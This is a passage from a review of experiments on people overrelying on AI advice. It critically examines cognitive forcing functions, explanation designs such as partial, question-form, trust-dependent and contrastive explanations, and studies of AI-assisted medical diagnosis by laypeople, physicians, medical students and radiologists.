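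The researchers scored the final answers on six yes-or-no criteria covering accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Answers averaged 5.77 when the model was right and 4.34 when it was wrong, and none of the forcing functions significantly reduced this gap. However, the model was wrong on the same four questions for everyone. Those questions may have been harder, so part of the gap might have remained without any AI. One was about the length of maternity leave, and the right answer was that the employee should ask a manager.

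Writing an answer before seeing the model's did not always keep the model's errors out of the final answer. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the model's wrong answer and adopted its claim. Other participants combined right and wrong text. For example, one answer said that employees could of course use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, then added the actual rule that they should use their own. A customer who reads this answer gets the correct rule along with a reason to ignore it. Combining right and wrong answers in this way is not possible in a yes-or-no decision.

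Ashktorab and colleagues also noticed a possible side effect. On tasks without forcing, people in the write-first group used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09), but the researchers suggest that people were making up for the extra effort on tasks with forcing. They recommend forcing only when the AI is unsure, and Buçinca and colleagues also proposed selective use. If the side effect is real, selective forcing could increase reliance on the answers shown without forcing, including mistakes the AI is confident about.

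### Possible reasons for the failures

People can think for a long time without finding an error they don't know how to recognise. O'Sullivan and Schofield mention a dispute in medicine over whether diagnostic errors come mainly from bias or from gaps in knowledge. They wrote their cases to require no advanced knowledge, but only one of 74 people solved the case about base rates. Solving it required taking into account how common something is, which a prompt to consider the opposite doesn't teach people to do.

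Lambe and colleagues' students could name the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but they often could not tell that it fitted better than their first idea. Missing knowledge does not explain the other failures well, because Ashktorab and colleagues' participants had the policy document in front of them, and people choosing a hotel could look up its price and ratings.

People who have to write about a recommendation may defend it instead of checking it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise this possibility because people who had to reply to warnings complied most often on the choices between named options, such as the hotels. But they did not test that difference statistically, and they call the explanation untested. The replies would be the natural evidence, since people who were justifying their choices should have argued for the chatbot's suggestion.

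Lambe and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which someone who struggles to think of six alternatives concludes that the first diagnosis must be right. If this happened, students asked for six alternatives should have become more confident in their first diagnosis than students asked for two, but confidence barely changed in either group. The students mostly kept their first diagnosis, but people can do that without looking for reasons to support it.

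Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest that writing a reply used up attention that people needed for judging the message. This is plausible because people were interrupted often. Judging from the published error counts, they had to write about 13 replies during 28 messages, including about four to messages that the script had meant to be harmless. The researchers cite brain-imaging evidence that people disregard warnings more when the warnings interrupt another task. But both groups with warnings got them at the same moments, so the interruption alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The writing itself would have to have used up the attention, and nobody measured attention or mental effort.

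This explanation doesn't fit the SLOW trial, where the checklist took almost no extra time. It more likely failed because people barely used it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through. An extra step can therefore fail because it demands too much or because people put too little effort into it, and fixing one problem makes the other worse.

The table shows 95% intervals for four comparisons with small samples. O'Sullivan and Schofield published the first interval, and the others are calculated from published averages and spreads, without correction for multiple comparisons.

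| Comparison | Result with forcing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SLOW checklist vs none, cases solved out of ten | 0.3 fewer | 0.94 fewer to 0.45 more |
| Two alternatives vs first impression, diagnoses right | 5 points lower | 14 lower to 4 higher |
| Warning with reply vs no help, compliance | 9 points lower | 18 lower to 1 higher |
| Warning with reply vs warning alone, compliance | 9 points higher | 1 lower to 20 higher |

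The medical trials are more informative than their size suggests. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants and analysed only 76, but their interval still excludes a gain of half a case in ten. The larger concern is that about three quarters of the 300 people they recruited dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The review of guided reflection found an average effect of 0.38, which would have meant a gain of nine or ten percentage points in Lambe and colleagues' experiment. That gain is well outside the experiment's interval, so a small sample is unlikely to fully explain why the results conflict.

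The sample in *AI Watchdog* was so small that the required reply could have reduced compliance by as much as the warning alone did, or not at all. The experiment gives no evidence that a reply adds protection, but it also does not show that a reply reduces it.

Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment was even less likely to detect a benefit, because the employees who took part rarely overrelied on the model. They used its text in 92% of cases when it was right but only 13% when it was wrong, or about 18 uses of wrong text in the whole experiment. Even if forcing had halved that kind of use, from 12 on tasks without it to 6 on tasks with it, the difference could have been due to chance.

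### What a forced pause measures

In a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that she was disappointed by studies in which interrupting people improves their decisions. If a moment's thought removes the mistakes, people were not deliberating before, so we may learn little from the result about the harder problem of people who reason carefully from wrong beliefs. Hullman also worried that stories of small nudges with big effects hide the different reasons people don't think.

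In the discussion below the post, Hullman proposed using the effect of a forcing function to estimate how much simply paying attention improves decisions. Researchers who design a new explanation would then have to show that it improves decisions more than an interruption does.

A failed experiment could show that inattention was not the problem, but only if the forcing function made people pay attention. The failed experiments provide little evidence that it did. SLOW users spent hardly any more time on each case, and the cartoon dog accepted any reply, regardless of length or content.

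One reader replied to Hullman that interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention to anything. This is a good reason to take forcing seriously as a practical measure, but it concedes that forcing only makes people pay attention. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) offers a stronger reply, arguing that forcing may give people a chance to think of alternatives before the AI's advice dominates. If so, its effect depends on when people think as well as how hard, and a pause before the advice should help more than the same pause afterwards.

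Some of the results fit this prediction. In the meal experiment, people could study the photograph before any advice appeared, whereas the cartoon dog asked for a reply only after the chatbot had presented its argument. Ashktorab and colleagues' write-first group is harder to reconcile with it, because those participants had their own answer and writing first still did not significantly protect them, although they rarely used wrong text to begin with.

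The paper recommends that people record their own judgment and at least one plausible alternative before they see an AI's recommendation, and then ask what evidence would distinguish the recommendation from the strongest alternative. Students in a study by Lambe and colleagues did something similar without AI. They often listed the right diagnosis, with evidence for and against it, but chose another.

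## Explanations redesigned to make people think

A checklist such as SLOW prompts doctors to consider the opposite but gives them no information about the patient. Some researchers have instead changed the explanation itself so that it prompts people to think about something specific, for example by leaving part of it out, phrasing it as a question or arguing against the AI's own answer.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

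A partial explanation might act as a cognitive forcing function, because people have to work out the rest themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this idea on two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

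Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. These results fit a plainer account than the idea that withholding information helps: explanations help people check the answer, and partial explanations help less. If leaving information out made people think, and that thinking caught more errors than the missing information would have, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more than full ones.

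Suppose an AI recommends a route of length 9 when one of length 7 exists. If the explanation lists both routes with their lengths, the reader can see the mistake at a glance. If it lists only the recommended route, the reader has to find the other one, which is most of the original task. The effort account would predict that leaving out the shorter route helps only if the extra thought it prompts makes up for this extra work.

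The gap may still have helped people, but by less than the lost information hurt them. Researchers could test this by comparing a partial explanation with one that contains the same information but looks complete. Routes and spelling are also both fairly easy to check. Gaps might work better where the full explanation is persuasive prose that readers can't check, because cutting an argument short makes it less persuasive.

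People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations, the inequality Buçinca and colleagues worried about in the meal experiment.

### Explanations put as questions

An explanation can be reworded as a question that gives the same information but leaves out the conclusion. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's verdict with a causal explanation (the reason for the verdict), and the rest got the relevant information as a question.

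An invented example is the statement "Crime fell in one town after it hired more police, so hiring police always lowers crime." In a causal explanation, the AI would call this invalid because one town's experience can't show what always happens. In the question version, it would ask, "If crime fell in one town after it hired more police, does it follow that hiring police always lowers crime?"

People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people in either of the other groups. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants and reports that the questions also made people want to check more sources before making up their minds.

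The AI in this experiment was always right, so nobody could overrely on it. Anyone who copied its verdicts would have had a perfect score, which means people with causal explanations did worse because they rejected some correct verdicts. The questions therefore seem to have reduced underreliance. People may accept a conclusion more readily when they have reached it themselves.

Questions could also protect people from wrong advice, since they give no verdict to copy, but a question can be leading. If the AI mistook a sound argument for a flawed one, asking "does it follow?" would hint at a flaw. Questions that only made people more suspicious would help them judge flawed statements but make them worse at judging sound ones, so a gain on flawed statements isn't enough to show that people reason better.

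### Arguments and pauses that depend on trust

An explanation that always raises doubts will also raise them about correct answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to limit this by intervening only when a person trusted the AI a great deal or very little.

For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions and were right 67% of the time without the AI. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients and were right 74% of the time without the AI. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Some laypeople instead used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

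Doctors' trust in the AI after one question predicted their reliance on it in the next. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study's reliance rates count only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

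The program added a short argument for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and a counter-explanation when trust was above 8. The counter-explanation kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. The table shows the ranges of improvement across the three combinations of task and AI, compared with the same advice without added text.

| Trust | Added text | Main error reduced | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
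|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Argument for the answer | Underreliance, by 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Overreliance, by 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, therefore comes from arguments that persuaded people who trusted the AI too little. The best result for people who trusted it too much was almost as large, at 36%. Both figures are reductions in the sum of two rates, the share of right advice that people rejected and the share of wrong advice they accepted. This sum can reach 200%, and it weights the two rates equally even if the AI is right far more often than wrong.

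Srinivasan and Thomason deliberately made the arguments for the AI's answer one-sided by instructing GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each option, whether or not it was correct. In many earlier experiments, arguments like these made wrong advice more persuasive. Here they did more good than harm because readers were rejecting so much correct advice.

The same explanations worked less well when they appeared with every question. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy and, with the well-calibrated AI, led laypeople with low trust to reject more correct advice. With the overconfident AI, constant counter-explanations left people with high trust worse off than no intervention did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop trusting all of them, and that people read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

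The comparison has another weakness, because the explanations can change how much people trust the AI. Someone who still rates it 9 after seeing many counter-explanations may be unusually trusting, which makes them hard to compare with people who rate it 9 without having seen any. The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each version. In most versions, fewer than ten people had enough disagreements at extreme levels of trust for the researchers to calculate individual rates.

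Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses without any added explanation, using laypeople and the well-calibrated AI. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not reduce underreliance. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* would predict that a pause helps more before the advice than after it. These results don't contradict that prediction, because everyone had already answered alone and the two pauses targeted opposite errors. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may explain part of the argument's benefit.

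In a final test, 60 laypeople got advice from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and half of them also got arguments that depended on their trust. These arguments reduced underreliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4% and overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. The sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2% across both levels of trust, and accuracy on these disagreements rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

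All of these interventions depended on people reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it instead, for example from the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings in new sessions. At detecting high or low trust, no method had an F1 score above 0.5 out of 1, which is what a method would score if half of the moments it flagged were false alarms and it missed half of the real ones.

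Asking people to rate their trust after each question seems to do little harm, since those who did so relied on the AI about as much as those who didn't. But participants also learned the right answer after every question, which gave them a basis for their ratings. A doctor, by contrast, may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, if at all.

### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely human one

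Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer without mentioning what the user might have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues call these explanations unilateral in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another.

Suppose an AI recommends swimming for someone with sore knees. A unilateral explanation might say that swimming strengthens the heart, burns energy and is easy on the joints. If most people would have suggested running, a contrastive explanation would leave out the shared benefits and point out that swimming puts less load on the knees than running does.

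The researchers built software that predicted an average person's answer, found where that answer differed from the AI's and used a language model to put the difference into words. They tested it on an exercise-recommendation task with 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI and another saw unilateral explanations. The other three saw the AI's choice contrasted with a predicted human answer, a random answer or the answer they had just given.

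People who saw contrasts with a predicted answer improved their skill at the task significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether overreliance changed. Better skills could reduce overreliance later, since people who know a task well can check an answer with less effort.

Contrasts with random answers improved skill less than contrasts with predicted ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparing any two options, regardless of how well the software predicts people's thinking. The experiment also measured only short-term learning.

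Having people answer first made no significant difference to accuracy or learning, but they felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI than people who saw contrasts with a predicted answer. Predicting the user's answer could therefore avoid some of the acceptability problem that the meal experiment raised. But when the AI is wrong and the predicted human answer is right, the user sees an explanation of why the right answer is wrong.

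### Questions about an AI's plan

An AI that writes a long document may first show an execution plan, a list of the steps it proposes to take. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, asking people to identify a plan's assumptions worked better than asking them to imagine a change to a key step, but neither exercise was clearly better than no exercise.

In the assumptions exercise, people picked a step of the plan and either chose the assumption behind it from a short list or wrote their own. They only had to do this for one step, but on average they did it for several. In the what-if exercise, people were asked to choose the most critical step and consider what would follow if it failed or changed. Another group did both exercises. The planted errors were an unsuitable step in one plan, a missing step in another and irrelevant steps in a third.

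Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.39). People found the assumptions exercise the least mentally demanding, but the difference was significant only in comparison with doing both exercises. They rated doing both as significantly more helpful than doing either one alone, although doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance. They also rated the what-if exercise as more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but that difference was not significant.

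Ghosh and colleagues conclude that analysing an argument is better suited to reviewing plans than testing hypotheses is, but another difference between the exercises could also explain the result. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. People in the assumptions group therefore got extra text about the plan they were checking, and some of it may have pointed towards the error.

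The paper's appendix makes it harder to judge whether the assumptions exercise was better than none. The main text reports the highest accuracy for that exercise, but a statistical model in the appendix puts its accuracy lowest, at 33%, compared with 52% for no exercise and 58% for the what-if exercise. The model also shows higher accuracy on plans with errors than on plans without them, the reverse of the main text. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded wrong answers as right ones. In that case, the 33% would be an error rate, and the assumptions exercise would have the highest accuracy in the model too. But even then, it would be unclear whether the exercise was better than none, because the appendix gives two very different *p*-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33.

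In separate interviews, 12 people tried both exercises while thinking aloud. Some who had skipped the plan or barely looked at the source document went back to them to answer the questions. One participant was unsure how to start checking a draft, but noticed while identifying assumptions that the plan relied on information missing from the source. Another said the what-if exercise "interrupted my thought process".

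### The effort each design takes and its cost when the AI is right

These designs differ in how often and how much effort they require. Partial explanations and questions give people something to work out every time, even when the AI's suggestion is correct. Trust-dependent pauses and counter-explanations take up time only when trust is high, but they can still cast doubt on a correct answer. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's examples, the AI correctly diagnoses a seven-year-old boy with laryngitis, and the counter-explanation presents the location of his pain as possible evidence of tonsillitis or pharyngitis. A contrastive explanation requires the least effort, since people only have to read a short comparison.

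The plan experiment found no sign that the extra questions made people reject good work. People who identified assumptions rejected error-free plans least often and people with no exercise rejected them most often, though the differences were not significant. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports less favourable results. Its design for prompting critical thinking reduced overreliance more effectively than more traditional explanations, but it may also increase underreliance and mental demand. Danry and Maes (2026), in *Augmenting Intuition*, accept that prompts to reflect are effective but object that they take effort, interrupt people's work and do not directly improve the intuitions behind most judgments.

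The harm from raising doubts also depends on the AI's accuracy. On the science questions, people were right 67% of the time alone, and the well-calibrated AI was right 71% of the time. There were only two options, so whenever a person and the AI disagreed, one of the two was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 55% of disagreements. Lowering overreliance by 14 points, as in the Llama test, would improve accuracy as long as underreliance rose by less than about 12 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, it would be right in about 90% of disagreements, and a rise in underreliance of only 1.5 points would cancel the gain.

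Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the person. They suggest that future systems could also base the decision to intervene on how confident the person and the AI are.

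## Medical diagnosis by laypeople and physicians with AI explanations

Most people in experiments on AI advice have no training in the task, so the results don't show whether knowledge protects people from a convincing but wrong explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, with 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

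The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, which is an ordinary mole. They first read a short tutorial on telling the two apart. An image classifier gave them advice that was right on exactly 10 of the 12 photographs. One group saw only its prediction and how confident it was. The others saw the prediction with one of three explanations:

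- a heat map of the parts of the image that had counted most
- three similar photographs
- a few lines of prose written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V a classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a layperson, so its explanations supported wrong diagnoses as readily as right ones.

Some participants answered on their own before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others saw the advice from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

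### Laypeople judging moles

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between people's unaided answers and their answers with the AI. Everyone in it had therefore already answered once on their own.

| Advice shown | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
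| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives matching figures for the published version. It reports a gain of about 13% from language-model explanations when the AI was right and a decline of about 21% when it was wrong.

Compared with the prediction alone, the language-model explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the net gain was about 2.9 points (0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5). The explanations would have no net benefit if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

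None of these three differences was significant on its own (*p* = 0.183 for the gain, 0.108 for the loss and 0.102 for the net effect). However, the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the explanation, by 11.3 points (*p* = 0.032). The evidence that explanations made people follow the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved diagnosis.

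The explanations prevented about 3.7 wrong answers for every one they added. They would still do more harm than good if the added errors were missed melanomas and the prevented ones were unnecessary visits to a doctor. Xu and colleagues don't report the split between melanomas and harmless moles for each kind of explanation. Across all four kinds of advice, people became 11.1 points more accurate at recognizing harmless moles but only 0.5 points more accurate at recognizing melanomas, which was not significant.

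Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 11 points more from prose than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar photographs. When the explanations were good, the formats did not differ significantly. This suggests that laypeople found prose persuasive even when specialists rated its content poorly.

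Highly rated explanations didn't protect people from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, highly rated prose lowered people's performance by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did (*p* = 0.033). An explanation can get a high rating and still support a wrong diagnosis if the signs it describes are visible in the photograph. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. A layperson who checked the sentence against the photograph could find it accurate and become more confident in the wrong answer.

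### Primary care physicians

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and any of their diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. With AI advice that was right about 79% of the time, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

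Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any kind of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Laypeople were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more. Comparing overreliance in the two groups would require knowing how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

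The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. Copying the AI would have been right about 79% of the time. Their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may partly have been a general reluctance to follow it.

Physicians' first diagnoses improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a language-model explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news office article by Zewe, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The averages fit that claim, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant. Compared with the prediction alone, the 95% interval for the explanation runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4.

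Explanations have helped specialists in at least one other experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on cancerous and harmless cases) rose from 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well (*p* = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

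Explanations also affected how well confidence matched accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study. Among physicians, the correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with language-model explanations. Among laypeople, language-model explanations weakened the link when the AI was wrong. This matters because doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis have less reason to order a test or ask a colleague than doctors who are unsure.

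### Medical students on the physicians' task

The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes them a better comparison group than the laypeople. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they got answers right only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were more common among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.037). On the physicians' task, though, participants could also be counted as deferential because they lacked knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both cases if the AI was wrong on two. Students may therefore have looked more deferential partly because they knew less.

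The same definition may help explain why deferential laypeople started out less accurate than the others (65.8% against 72.5%). To count as deferential, people had to end up wrong on both photographs that the AI got wrong, and many of them had probably been wrong about at least one of these from the start. The gap is less than one photograph in 12, so those early errors could account for much of it. Xu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the people who most need help are the most easily misled, which may still be true.

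### Students who began with the right answer

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 written cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five medications to show which they thought was best, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Their payment depended on how many points they put on the right medication. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, and students working alone had scored 61.7% on similar questions.

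Explanations raised the share of points that students put on the right medication from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Overall, the share rose by 3.3 points.

The next table divides these results by whether the student's first choice was right. The last two columns show the share of points on the right medication after the advice.

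| First choice | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students correct mistakes but also led students to abandon right answers. Even without an explanation, students who started with the right medication put only about a third of their points on it after seeing wrong advice. The advice swayed them this strongly even though they had all answered before seeing it, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

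Khanna and colleagues also divided students by competence, meaning how often their first choices were right, and by confidence. The last column of this table gives the result of the net-effect formula for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Students | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More competent, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
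| Less competent, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The paper calls the students in the second row "humble experts", though they were students with above-average scores. They lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, but they also scored highest without explanations. In that condition, they put 22.4% of their points on the right medication when the AI was wrong, compared with 8.6% and 10.6% for the two less competent groups. The analysis was exploratory, and explanations of wrong advice did not harm competent students significantly more than less competent ones.

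Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only to less competent users. They estimate a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 from giving explanations to everyone. But the 4.7 appears to be the gain among the less competent half. If the other half saw no explanations and gained nothing, the average gain across all users would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from giving everyone explanations.

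The experiment also compared showing students a single recommendation with showing them GPT-4o's top two choices and their probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the right medication by 3.1 with a single recommendation and by 6.6 with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty made the harm from explanations worse. Explanations removed much of the benefit of showing probabilities, but students who saw both still put more points on the right medication (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%). One reason may be that the second choice was sometimes right.

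### Explanations written to mislead

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital placements. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, correct explanations or misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from true statements and ended in a false conclusion, and one group of students saw only these.

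According to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option the explanation promoted. Students without explanations chose those options about 20% of the time. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale.

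Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The misleading explanations clearly steered students, but the result for correct ones is strange. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary that discusses the trial, describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified. If they had pointed to the right option as plainly as the misleading ones did to a wrong one, students who followed them should have scored far above 23%. The difference in effect may therefore come from how directly each kind indicated an answer.

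The effect also varied by question. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw an explanation chose the wrong answer it promoted, compared with 18% of those who didn't see one. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. No group saw an AI's answer without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the harm caused by the explanations from the harm caused by the suggested answers.

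### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Radiologists are specialists in the kind of judgment that Xu and colleagues' physicians found so hard. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case. One group had no AI help, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

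- a standard answer with little or no reasoning
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The table's second column gives the share of cases in which GPT-4's only or first diagnosis was right. The ranges in the third column reflect whether the explanation was correct.

| Output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI |
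|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 |

Radiologists performed clearly better with AI than without it only when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning (*p* = 0.001). They also scored 7.2 points higher with this reasoning than with the standard answer (*p* = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists judging the AI's answer better when they could see its reasoning.

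The adherence figures do little to support that explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the standard answer. Part of their advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got one more of the 20 cases right, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage if the advice on the other cases was equally good.

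Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the standard answer (*p* = 0.016). But in cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. It also uses fewer cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

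The standard answer averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for step-by-step reasoning, and the published example lists findings that support the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a longer one more than it compares an explanation with no explanation.

The results for the list of five diagnoses are surprising, because doctors are taught to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Because the radiologists did not have to generate the alternatives themselves, the list may have replaced the thinking it was supposed to encourage. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and some of its wrong first choices may have been harder to spot.

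### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors answer before they see an AI's advice, but their results offer limited support for this. Final accuracy was almost the same whether people or the AI answered first, both for laypeople (*p* = 0.650) and for physicians (*p* = 0.572).

The recommendation is based on findings about deference. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI advice came first, but the difference was not significant for any kind of advice (*p* = 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, for advice with language-model explanations, but the paper's main text reports no significance test for it. The abstract nevertheless reports worse outcomes for both groups when incorrect AI advice came first.

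Xu and colleagues had people who saw the advice first answer again with the advice hidden, so that both groups made two decisions. In ordinary use, people usually see the advice and answer once. If reconsidering without the advice helps people notice its mistakes, the experiment may understate the benefit of answering first.

A trial with a more interactive system found a small advantage for seeing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as reference works and web searches, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point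 difference was not significant (*p* = 0.22), but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (*p* = 0.026).

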